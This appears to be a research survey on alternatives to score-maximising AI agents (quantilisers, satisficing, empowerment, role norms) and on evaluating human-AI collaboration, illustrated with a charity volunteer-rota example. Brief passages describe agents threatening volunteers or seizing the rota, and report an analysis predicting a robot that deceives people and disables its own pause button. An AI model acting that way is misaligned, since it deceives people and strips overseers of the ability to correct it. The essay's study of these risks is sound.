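Sometimes a person can't make the judgements that any of these methods requires. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, explains in a talk that this happens when experts know much more than the person they advise. That person can't simply check the result, because it may take ten years to appear, or the reasoning, because it depends on knowledge they lack. He suggests factored evaluation, which means breaking a question down until each part is easy to judge.

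In Ought's experiments, people had to choose between two answers about a wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp, without reading the source article. By asking smaller questions, they could reduce the choice to comparing two short quotations. Stuhlmüller presents this as an idea still being tested. It would suit some of the charity's questions, since a hard question like "is this rota fair?" can be broken into easier ones like "who had the early start three weeks running?"

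The charity could also use different methods for different work. Approval suits the few actions that are hard to undo, such as an email to every volunteer, because staff have time to think carefully about each one. A rubric is more practical for hundreds of routine messages, as long as someone regularly reads a few of them without using the rubric. Comparisons are most useful when the coordinator can tell which of two rotas is better but can't yet say why.

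## Should the agent maximise at all?

A maximising agent will look for the plan that scores highest on whatever objective the charity chooses. That plan is also the one most likely to score highly because of a mistake in the objective. Some researchers have therefore proposed that the agent should maximise its score less aggressively, or pursue something other than a score for the task.

### Choosing at random from the best

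In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantiliser. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and would do so even if that caused a crash. A quantiliser needs a score and a trusted distribution of actions, such as a record of what competent people have done. It ranks those actions by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by how often people chose it. If q is 1, it imitates people. As q approaches 0, it behaves more like a maximiser limited to things people have done.

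Suppose the charity has 100 messages that the coordinator has sent to volunteers, and the agent scores each by how many shifts it would fill. One message hinted that people who turned down shifts would lose their place, and it did 50 points of harm that the score leaves out. The other 99 did none, so the average harm is 0.5. If the threatening message scores highest, a maximiser sends it every time. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random from the ten highest-scoring messages, so it sends the threatening one at most one time in ten, and the expected harm is at most 5.

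The same limit holds however the harm is spread. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, the quantiliser's probability Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q, because it discards the other actions and scales up the ones it keeps. If the harm c(a) is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

With q at 0.1 and a baseline harm of 0.5, this gives 0.5/0.1 = 5. Nobody has to know which action is harmful or why. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple.

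A smaller q raises both the score and the possible harm. Suppose the scores of the coordinator's messages follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, in the same units as the harm.

| q | Average score | Most harm to expect | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 10.1 | 2 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 12.0 | 5 | 7.0 |
| 0.01 | 15.7 | 50 | −34.3 |

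*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that the right quantiliser has the best worst-case guarantee of any method if the effects missing from the score can only do harm. Methods that maximise a weighted sum of the score and similarity to human behaviour have no such guarantee, because they can select a single action that is terrible.

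The guarantee fails if the missing effects can also be good. The coordinator's messages might upset some volunteers and cheer others, so that their average effect is zero. A quantiliser could keep the upsetting messages and drop the cheering ones. Carey shows that if neither the good nor the bad effects are limited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

### Many choices in a row

The bound applies to a single choice, but the charity's agent makes hundreds of choices. Suppose the coordinator picks insistent or polite reminders at random each week, with equal probability. The chance of twelve insistent weeks in a row is then 1 in 4,096. Insistent reminders fill more shifts, so an agent that quantilises every week with q = 0.5 always sends them. Each choice makes an action at most twice as likely, but twelve choices can make a sequence 2¹², or 4,096, times as likely. If volunteers tolerate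 a few insistent weeks but leave after twelve, the weekly bound hardly protects the charity. If the harm from each week adds up, the total is still at most 1/q times the baseline.

The agent could instead choose once, from the best half of all twelve-week plans. Twelve insistent weeks would then be only twice as likely as before. But the average number of insistent weeks would rise only from 6 to about 7.4, so the agent would also fill fewer shifts. The charity would also need a trusted distribution of whole plans, but it has records of messages, not of earlier twelve-week projects. *Embedded Agency* raises the general question of where trusted distributions come from.

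*Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the idea to long tasks and gives an efficient algorithm for it. The paper models the unknown harm as a penalty at each step. Such a penalty can capture the harm from a series of reminders only if the state includes a count of them, so someone must again know in advance what will matter later.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated games by ranking recordings of human play on a flawed score and training agents to imitate the highest-scoring ones. In one game, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a maximising agent leaned until it fell over. In another, the maximiser trapped a pinball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilisers did better than maximisers at what the designer wanted in all three games. But plain imitation did somewhat better than quantilising in two of them, including pinball, the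 only game to which the guarantee applied.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 technical report, argues that limiting how much an agent optimises is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it makes the agent worse at everything it plans. That objection matters less for a task like writing a welcome message, where any of the ten best versions will usually be good enough.

### Aiming for good enough

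The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behaviour that aims at an acceptable level instead of the best possible one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) treats this as a different kind of goal, not just a cheaper way to maximise, because behaviour changes once the level is reached. Its learning rule values each option by

(share of past attempts) × (average result − acceptable level)

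Suppose the agent has run eight recruitment stalls, which averaged 6 sign-ups, and two school visits, which averaged 7. It scores each option by multiplying the option's share of past attempts by its average minus the acceptable level. If the acceptable level is 5, stalls score 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and visits score 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the agent keeps running stalls. If the level is 8, stalls score −1.6 and visits −0.2, so it tries more visits. If the level is too high, the agent never settles on an option.

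A satisficer with the goal "fill at least 80% of shifts" may still fill 100% by any means available, because the goal has no upper limit. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, therefore allow the target to have one. Their agent receives several measures and a set of acceptable totals, such as ten apples or oranges in any mix for at most €1 each. After each step, it sets a new target for the remaining work that keeps the expected total within the original set. The paper proves that this always works if the target was achievable at the start.

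The guarantee covers only the expected total, so it has the same weakness as the limit on average complaints. If the charity wants 24 to 30 new volunteers, the agent could meet the guarantee by choosing at random between a drive that brings in 40 and a notice that brings in 20, even though neither result is within the range.

A bigger objection is that an agent can reach a moderate target by extreme means. It could fill 85% of shifts by threatening volunteers, or by cancelling the shifts that are hard to fill. A moderate target removes the incentive to exceed it, but doesn't make the agent choose reasonable means of reaching it.

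Dima and colleagues respond that an agent with an easy target usually has many ways to meet it, and can use that freedom to be careful. It could choose at random among adequate actions, stay close to how people normally do the job, or avoid situations where a fault could cause chaos. They advise against fully optimising these criteria, which are also imperfect. They also suggest preferring plans whose results vary little, but this could encourage an agent to take over the rota so that nobody else can disturb the total. Their published experiments measured how much computation the planning needs in small random environments, not whether the agent avoided harm.

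### Leaving people able to choose

An agent could also help people without having a target for the task, by making them better able to achieve whatever they decide they want. Researchers call this ability empowerment. The original measure, from 2005, is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. If the coordinator can choose between four rotas and always gets the one they choose, their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the agent publishes its own rota regardless of what the coordinator picks, their empowerment is 0 bits.

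*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that assistants increase this ability instead of guessing the person's goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made the approach work in larger environments. It measured the ability by how much a person's current action helps predict later states, given how the person and the assistant actually behave, and trained a neural network to estimate this quantity.

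They tested this in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, pairing their assistant with a program that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair earned 91 points, compared with 69 for a random assistant, 39 for one that inferred the cook's reward, and 5 for the method from *AvE*. Because the random assistant came second, the comparison is little evidence of how strong the other methods are. They also didn't test their assistant with real people.

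They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment guarantees a person a higher minimum average reward. The proof assumes the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. The charity's staff have no use for most possible rotas, so this assumption doesn't describe them well.

### Stopping where a decision begins

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. The method starts with finished programs. A language model estimates how predictable each continuation is, and the assistant learns to write the predictable part and then stop. Predictable text carries little information about where the program is going, so the person loses little control when the assistant writes it. At the charity, an agent trained this way might fill in the dates and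 opening hours on a rota, then leave the coordinator to decide who lifts heavy items.

Eighteen people each tried this assistant and an ordinary one for 15 minutes on a programming problem, without knowing which was which. Of these, 78% would rather use the new one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. In separate tests with a simulated programmer, the method roughly tripled the success rate of assistants trained only to imitate the programs. All the problems came from programming competitions, and Ellis and colleagues note that everyday code can be quite different.

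The method needs no ratings from users, so it avoids the incentive to flatter them. But a choice can be predictable and still important. If the coordinator has given Amina the early start three weeks running, the agent may confidently do the same again, even though it should leave that decision open.

### Measuring power over the long term

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, look further ahead and consider several people at once. For each goal a person might have, the agent estimates the probability p that they would achieve it, allowing for their mistakes. Their power is

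log₂(p₁² + p₂² + …)

If the coordinator can reliably get either of two rotas, the sum is 2 and their power is 1 bit. If they can only choose between two lotteries, each giving an even chance of two different rotas, four rotas are possible, each with p = ½. The sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so their power is 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards an agent for making choices reliable.

The formula for combining different people's power heavily penalises leaving anyone with little. With the recommended settings, an agent at a single moment tries to minimise the sum of 1/X over all people, where X is each person's total inside the logarithm. If the coordinator and the supervisor each have two reliable options, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the supervisor is left with one option, their term becomes 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however many options the coordinator gains.

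The agent also avoids offering too many options, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a long list. Under the same settings, the best number is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably someone picks what they want. If β is 2, the agent would show the coordinator about six rotas. It would also ask for confirmation before irreversible steps. Heitzig and Potham don't want the agent to fully maximise even this measure, so it is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one.

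In their experiment, a robot shared a small grid with a simulated person who couldn't open a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Their analysis also predicts that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, and might disable its own pause button if it considered itself helpful enough. Heitzig and Potham say it's unclear whether this is undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased people's total power. But this assumes that their measure of power is right. A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the formula for individual power from seven axioms and leaves large-scale tests to a companion paper.

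### Whose power, and are more options better?

Someone has to decide whose power the agent should count. Myers and colleagues assume a single person, and point out that anyone could reverse the sign of the objective to weaken a political opponent. At the charity, an agent that counted only the staff might let the coordinator reassign any volunteer without asking. If it counted volunteers too, it might let them swap shifts, which would reduce the coordinator's control. Heitzig and Potham's formula protects whoever has the least power, but only among the people it includes.

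More options aren't always welcome either. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who can travel less freely once they have a child, though an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one. Similarly, a volunteer who promises to come every Saturday gives up some freedom, but if an agent tried only to keep volunteers free to cancel, the coordinator wouldn't have a dependable rota. A measure that covered both people could account for how the volunteer's promise adds to the coordinator's power. But Heitzig and Potham's formula gives every possible goal equal weight, so the ability to hold all shifts at midnight counts as much as the ability to keep volunteers. Excluding silly goals would help, but someone would have to judge which goals matter.

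Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for the person's reward, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. Empowerment also gives the agent little guidance on whether to work on sign-ups or retention. It may be more useful for protecting the staff's options while they decide. The earlier rule that staff must be able to restore the old rota protects one important option without requiring anyone to measure power.

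### Following the norms of a role

People in ordinary jobs rarely maximise anything; they do what a good assistant, nurse or accountant is supposed to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI assistant should likewise meet the standards that suit its role, instead of trying to satisfy one person's preferences or follow human norms in general. They point out that people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is harmless or helpful, not whether they personally want it. On this view, the ratings are evidence about the standard the AI should follow.

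This would help at the charity, because staff know a lot about what an assistant should do before they know what "improve" means. A good assistant reports bad news to the director, keeps a volunteer's health problems private, and doesn't play colleagues off against each other. The Monday reports would fail that standard even though the staff came to like them.

The reply is that norms are incomplete too. If the agent notices from someone's messages that they may be ill, the norms of an office assistant's role don't settle whether it should quietly give them lighter work, ask them, or ignore what it noticed. Norms can also conflict, as when the director asks why a volunteer left and the reason is private.

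Norms also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises the usual training methods for relying on people's judgements from when the data was collected, even though users and the world keep changing. An agent that learned its role from such data would have the same problem. Role norms narrow the range of acceptable plans a lot, but somebody still has to choose among the remaining plans and update the norms.

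Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study how an agent could learn when to put a rule ahead of its task. They compare an agent that gives the task and the rule fixed weights with one that learns from what people reward. With fixed weights, a valuable enough task outweighs the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. In any given situation, the learning agent ends up taking each action as often as people reward it.

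Later training can weaken what the agent has learned, however. Suppose staff rewarded keeping a rule in 90 of 100 cases, and the agent breaks the rule in proportion to the cases where keeping it wasn't rewarded, so 10% of the time. If 20 later training exercises reward only finishing the task, this rises to 30 out of 120, or 25%, and after 80 exercises it reaches half. With ten times as much experience at the start, reaching half would take 800 exercises. Later training doesn't weaken a hard prohibition, but Brennan and colleagues show that a mistaken one can be harmful because the agent can't learn to abandon it. This supports keeping prohibitions for the few actions that could do serious damage and that staff are sure should be prohibited.

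### What has anyone tested?

| Proposal | Closest test to real work | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilisers | Three simulated games | Recorded human play |
| Aspiration-based agents | Planning in small random environments | None |
| Empowerment | Code suggestions in 15-minute sessions | 18 programmers |
| Long-term human power | A small grid with a locked door | None |
| Learned rules of conduct | Small neural networks | None |
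| Role-based norms | Existing assistants trained on people's ratings | Raters and users |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that existing training already teaches assistants the norms of their role, whatever its designers call it. If so, role-based norms are widely used, including on long tasks, but that doesn't show they work better than another objective. None of the other tests lasted for days or involved people who were still working out what they wanted.

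Task length could matter most for empowerment. An assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program for 15 minutes leaves the programmer in control, but an agent that does all the routine work on the rota for twelve weeks might leave the coordinator unable to manage the rota alone. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent plan as if it might break down at any time, so that it has a reason to keep people able to work without it.

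## How should work done with people be evaluated?

A count of filled shifts wouldn't show whether the coordinator could still manage the rota alone. Most benchmarks for agents wouldn't show this either, because they score what an agent finishes without help. They also don't measure how the agent responded to corrections, how much of the staff's time the work took, whether staff understand the result, or whether they will still find it useful in week 30.

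### Agents working alone

Tests without people are still a sensible place to start, because staff have to make up for whatever the agent can't do. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects, collected from people with varied backgrounds, in a simulated world with 70 web applications. Later parts of each project depended on earlier decisions, calculations and files, and a project could take thousands of steps. Automatic checks and graders marked each project against an average of 195 criteria.

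The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal set of tools, and 38.5% with more elaborate agent software. No combination of model and software finished a whole project. Agents did substantially worse on subtasks inside a full project than on the same subtasks given separately, so part of the difficulty comes from the length of the work.

These figures don't show how much help the agents would have needed. One early correction might rescue a project, or a person might have to redo every step.

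A test without human participants can still evaluate more than the finished product. *sudo L7* (2026) tests whether coding agents can take on the responsibilities of senior engineers, and more than half of the criteria an attempt must meet concern something other than working code. An agent can fail an attempt by not flagging a risk or by overstating a single claim, and even the strongest agents pass only about half their attempts. Such criteria check whether the agent gave people what they need to understand the work, but not whether anyone understood it.

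A test of how an agent responds to people has to include input for it to respond to. *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage professional projects, sets a useful standard for this input. New requirements, new materials or substantive comments have to arrive during the work. Comments from a simulated manager count, but error messages from a tool don't.

### Simulated users

In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a simulated user in 138 tasks grouped into 32 scenarios, such as building a board game and then adding features to it. Whenever an agent scored below 60% on a task, the simulated user told it which criteria it had failed and why, and the agent tried again. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 56.5%, and needed 1.46 attempts per task, while the weakest model scored 27.0% and needed 1.79.

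To check the simulator, four experts explained the failed criteria in 50 runs, and four others rated how closely the simulator's explanations matched, giving an average of 4.69 out of 5. The simulator can therefore explain a known fault much as an expert would. But the charity's coordinator has no list of criteria and may not notice the fault, so the test measures how agents respond to unusually complete criticism.

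Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, gave the simulated user a more active part. The user had information the agent lacked, and both could edit a shared document or send messages at any time without taking turns. They planned trips, wrote surveys of related research and analysed tables of data. The researchers scored separately whether the pair delivered a result within a step limit and how good the delivered results were. These are GPT-4o's figures for travel planning:

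| | Delivered | Quality of delivered plans | Quality if a missing plan counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.516 |
| Agent with simulated user | 74.5% | 0.641 | 0.478 |

Plans made with the user were better when finished, but fewer of them were finished. Whether collaboration helped overall depends on how bad it is to end up with no plan.

In a second version with real users, people preferred the best collaborative agents' results to those of agents working alone for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of research surveys. But people may favour work they helped to make. Communication failures also occurred in 65% of these cases. The models are now very old, so the method is more useful than the scores.

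### Do simulated users behave like people?

Much of the research on this question uses *τ-bench* (2024), in which a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The paper acknowledges that the simulated customer could have trouble with reasoning, calculation and memory. In one case, the customer didn't check a lamp's features before accepting the agent's recommendation.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a more general problem, "benevolence bias", the tendency of simulated users to be too cooperative. An agent could do well with such a user but struggle with a coordinator who answers half a question between phone calls. Some researchers have built simulated users who are malicious or emotionally manipulative, but the coordinator is only busy, so these may be no closer to the people the agent will meet.

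The most direct way to check a user simulator is to replace it with people and change nothing else. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes such an experiment on 165 *τ-bench* tasks, with the agent and scoring unchanged. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses *τ-bench*, concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for people.

The choice of simulated partner can also change the result. In *CollabBench* (2026), agents played cooperative games with simulated partners. When the partners had varied personalities, scores in a cooking game were 23.1% lower than with the standard partner, and a household game took 9.3% more steps. This compares simulated partners with each other, not with people, but it shows a developer could raise an agent's score just by choosing an easier partner.

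Most simulated users, like the one in *LHAW*, start with a complete goal, so they can't test whether an agent helps people who are still working out what they want.

### Recording professionals at work

*KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations as they worked with AI on problems from their own jobs. Each person did two sessions of about an hour, mostly with Claude, and the recordings total 115 hours of video. The problems had to require professional knowledge, take at least five steps and end in something concrete.

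Of the 692 AI contributions the researchers labelled, people used 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. In legal work, they modified 41%. Much of this happened outside the chat. One architect rebuilt a floor plan from Claude in design software, keeping the zoning but correcting the lobby and storage areas. An agent with access only to the conversation would have missed those corrections. Similarly, the charity's agent might record a rota as accepted even though the coordinator rewrote half of it on the warehouse whiteboard.

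People can accept work that isn't good, and the sessions were too short to show whether the results stayed useful. But the recordings show what people did with the AI's work, which can't be learned from a final score.

Hayati and colleagues then tested whether AI models could judge the collaboration from the recordings. People had rated their satisfaction and the quality of the output from 1 to 5, and more than half of the ratings were 5. No model had a smaller average error than always guessing the most common rating. The best model's rank correlation with people's satisfaction ratings was 0.38, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted an average of 4.83 when people gave the collaboration the lowest rating and 4.95 when they gave it the highest.

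A charity that relied on such a judge would therefore hear that nearly everything was going well. Because so few ratings were low, it is hard to measure exactly how bad the models are at spotting poor collaboration. Showing the models more of the workflow didn't consistently improve their forecasts of whether people would use a contribution.

### Is the pair better than either alone?

Suppose an outside judge scores rotas out of 100. The coordinator working alone averages 52, the agent alone averages 60, and the two together average 58.

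| Comparison | Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pair minus person alone | +6 | Does the coordinator make better rotas with the agent's help? |
| Pair minus agent alone | −2 | Does the coordinator's involvement improve the agent's rotas? |
| Agent alone minus person alone | +8 | Whose rotas are better if only one of them does the work? |

Both figures are accurate, so a company selling the agent could advertise the gain of 6 points, and a director who wanted to cut the coordinator's hours could cite the loss of 2.

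Averages can also hide the most important cases. Suppose an agent working alone on ten weekly rotas scores 70 in each of eight ordinary weeks and 20 in each of two exam weeks, when students are unavailable. Staff and the agent working together score 60 in the ordinary weeks and 50 in the exam weeks. The agent alone has the higher average, 60 to 58, but working together avoids the two very low scores. If staff can tell in advance which weeks will be difficult, they can leave the ordinary ones to the agent and work with it on the others, for an average of 66.

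Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson argued in 2025 for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. According to *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson's reason is that testing agents alone doesn't measure how well AI augments people or how well the two collaborate. The rota example supports this, but it also shows that the pair's score means little without scores for the person and the agent each working alone.

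*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 people and five models on programming tasks, both separately and together. The models alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and people working with AI passed 31.11%.

That result comes partly from how the tasks were chosen and designed. The researchers kept a type of task only if a common commercial model solved at most 5% of its examples and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. They also included tedious work and unfamiliar algorithms to make working alone inefficient for people. *CentaurEval* measures how much a person and a model can gain by working together on tasks designed to need both, but not how often ordinary work needs both. New models may solve some of the tasks alone, and the researchers would then have to replace those tasks.

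*UpBench* instead uses 322 paid freelance jobs from Upwork. Experienced freelancers write 5 to 20 criteria for each job and grade the results, which can come from an AI working alone or with a person. However, Yi and colleagues chose only fixed-price jobs with clearly defined requirements, so a request like "Improve how we handle volunteers" would not have qualified. They left out hourly jobs because the scope was ambiguous.

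### Randomised trials

When people choose whether to use AI, they may use it for easier tasks, which makes it look more helpful than it is. METR avoided this in an early 2025 trial by randomly deciding whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task they had listed from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, even though they had expected it to save time.

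METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR's update of February 2026 gives the results:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| The 10 who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the newer results unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

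Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five would take nine hours and five would take two. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, although AI would save 45% across all ten. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because METR can randomise only the tasks it receives.

Other problems arose after assignment. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some produced work of different quality in the two conditions. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long the first task had taken.

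METR thinks its estimates probably understate the real benefit but can't say by how much. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a 20% speed-up using values deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. Its author doesn't present this as a best guess.

METR is considering several changes, including shorter trials with higher pay and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI, but even more people might then refuse to take part. Even with these changes, time saved would be an incomplete measure of success, because a developer can finish sooner but understand the program less well.

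### Scoring how the work was done

Process measures score what happened along the way. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models three times each on 36 technical tasks, such as making a program faster. An automatic check scored successive versions, and the researchers used those results to calculate three process scores between 0 and 1:

- Solution framing is high if the agent finds a good approach early.
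- Execution is high if its changes run and give correct results, with a deduction for failed builds.
- Feedback control is high if it keeps its best result and recovers after a change that makes things worse.

| Model | Final score | Solution framing | Execution | Feedback control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |

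The final scores are almost the same, but GPT-5.5 was better at making changes that worked, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at recovering from setbacks. That doesn't prove Gemini would respond better to the coordinator, because the feedback in these tests came from an automatic check, not from people.

Across repeated runs, the best and worst models were 0.237 apart on their average scores but only 0.122 apart on the best of three runs. Weaker models sometimes found good solutions, but less reliably than stronger ones. The charity gets only one attempt, so it should care more about the average.

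These process scores need a trustworthy score for each version, which the charity doesn't have. *AgentLens* (2026) instead compares the steps a coding agent took with those of runs known to be good. This can reveal "lucky passes", where an agent reaches a working solution by a poor process, and failures that came close to a good process. Its score ranks a successful run above a failed one about 77% of the time. But an agent could lose points for solving a problem in an unusual way.

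A process score is worth having only if it adds information beyond the result and the cost. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tested this with language models as judges. Four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters added no detectable information, but a judge with 32 billion parameters did when reading the same records. A process score is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher names the judge.

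People's part in the process needs measures of its own. Shao and colleagues calculated how evenly the partners shared the initiative:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are each partner's share of the messages that directed the work or established a shared understanding. If each sends half of them, H is 1. If the coordinator sends nine out of ten, it is about 0.47, and if one partner sends them all, H is set to 0. A higher value isn't always better. Staff might rightly direct nearly everything in the first fortnight.

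### Usefulness for the effort

A good result may not be worth having if it takes too much of the staff's time. *AgencyBench* compares results with effort in a simple way, by dividing an agent's score by its number of attempts. GPT-5.2 gets 56.5 / 1.46, or about 39 points per attempt. But attempts are a crude measure of human effort, because explaining a fault can take anywhere from a minute to an afternoon.

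Dividing by hours would be better, though the ratio can still mislead. Suppose one agent improves the rotas by 12 points and takes six hours of staff time a week, while another improves them by 3 points and takes one hour. The second agent gains 3 points an hour and the first gains 2. But the first agent adds 9 more points than the second for five more hours, or 1.8 points an hour, and the charity might gladly spend those hours. It should look at the benefit and the hours separately before dividing one by the other.

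The human effort required can also change over time. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) describes a team of software agents that proposed improvements to its own methods, each of which needed a person's approval. Proposals per completed task rose from 0.40 in the first project to 1.50 in the last, although the researchers had expected the agents to need less of that person's attention as they learned. The later projects were smaller, which may explain part of the rise. The person applied 36 of the 88 proposals, rejected none and left the rest undecided. A log of approvals can therefore mean either that the proposals were good or that nobody had time to examine them.

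### Slow, costly and hard to repeat?

The main objection to studies with people is practical, because people work slowly, have to be paid, and respond differently from one another. The model being tested may also be out of date by the time a trial ends. METR, for example, published its update six months after starting its second trial.

Studies without human partners aren't always cheaper, though. Hayati and colleagues paid participants $100 each, or $5,000 in total, plus bonuses for extra time. *Beyond Final Scores* involved no human partners, but Li and colleagues spent about $100,000 running models for it. The $5,000 leaves out the work of recruiting people and labelling the videos, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

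Researchers can also reduce how much of people's time they need. They can first test agents with simulated users, which can expose an agent that ignores corrections entirely, and then test only the agents that pass with people. They can also reuse recordings. Anyone can test a new model as a judge on the *KOLAB* videos, although the videos can't show how the professionals in them would have responded to a different agent.

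Surveys are another option. In May 2026, METR called them a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, because they are cheap but people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions. METR's *February 2026 progress report* mentions automated analysis of agents' transcripts as another possibility. This would avoid relying on people's memory but miss whatever happens outside the chat.

The objection is strongest for a single project like the charity's, because nobody can rerun the same twelve weeks with the same staff and no agent. The charity can still collect evidence that would change its mind, as long as it decides what to collect before it knows how the work has gone.

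### A plan for the charity

Before 3 March, the staff agree on the measures, the records and the dates. They can revise the objective later through the log, but the original measures stay in every report.

| Part of the plan | Fixed before the start | What may change | Who decides on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Every change needs evidence and an entry in the log | The objective itself | Director |
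| Measures | Unfilled shifts, newcomers who return within two weeks, staff hours, injuries | Staff may add measures but not drop any | Director |
| Records | The supervisor's attendance sheets and the staff's own time sheets | Wording of definitions | Coordinator |
| Dates | The month before the start, then weeks 6, 12 and 30 | Extra checks | Any of the three |
| Outside judge | A coordinator from another charity, who isn't told who made each rota | Which rotas to compare | Supervisor |

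The agent can't change any of this, and it doesn't keep the records. If staff add a measure in week eight, the report includes the date they added it, because they might have chosen the measure after noticing that its results looked good.

To measure how the agent responds to correction, the coordinator notes each correction and whether they have to repeat it. If they have to mention the exam period three times, that counts against the agent even if the final rota is right. For one week in each month, all three staff record the time they spend explaining, checking and repairing the agent's work. For comparison, they also recorded the time they spent on their ordinary volunteer work in the month before the agent started.

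In week 12, the coordinator makes a rota without the agent and explains it to the supervisor. If making the rota takes much longer than it did in February, or the coordinator can't explain why newcomers no longer get the early shifts, the charity has become dependent on the agent. In week 30, the supervisor counts the volunteers who still come and rings some of those who left, because a survey of those who stayed would miss them.

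For the three-way comparison, the coordinator, the agent and the pair each make rotas for different past weeks, chosen at random, and the outside judge scores them. Nobody will work from these rotas, so a bad one does no harm. With only a few weeks for each, the charity would detect a difference of 20 points but probably not one of 2.

The charity could also run a small trial, randomly assigning each newcomer to the agent's welcome or the old one. Even with eight newcomers a week for twelve weeks, each group would have only 48 people. If 42% of one group returned and 60% of the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +38 percentage points, which would be encouraging but not conclusive. Several charities could pool their results if they defined "returned" the same way.

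At the end, each of the three writes down whether volunteer handling has improved, and why, before reading the others' answers. The director decides whether to keep the agent, but the report includes all three verdicts rather than their average. If the director is pleased with retention while the coordinator is working four more hours a week, an average would hide the disagreement they need to settle.
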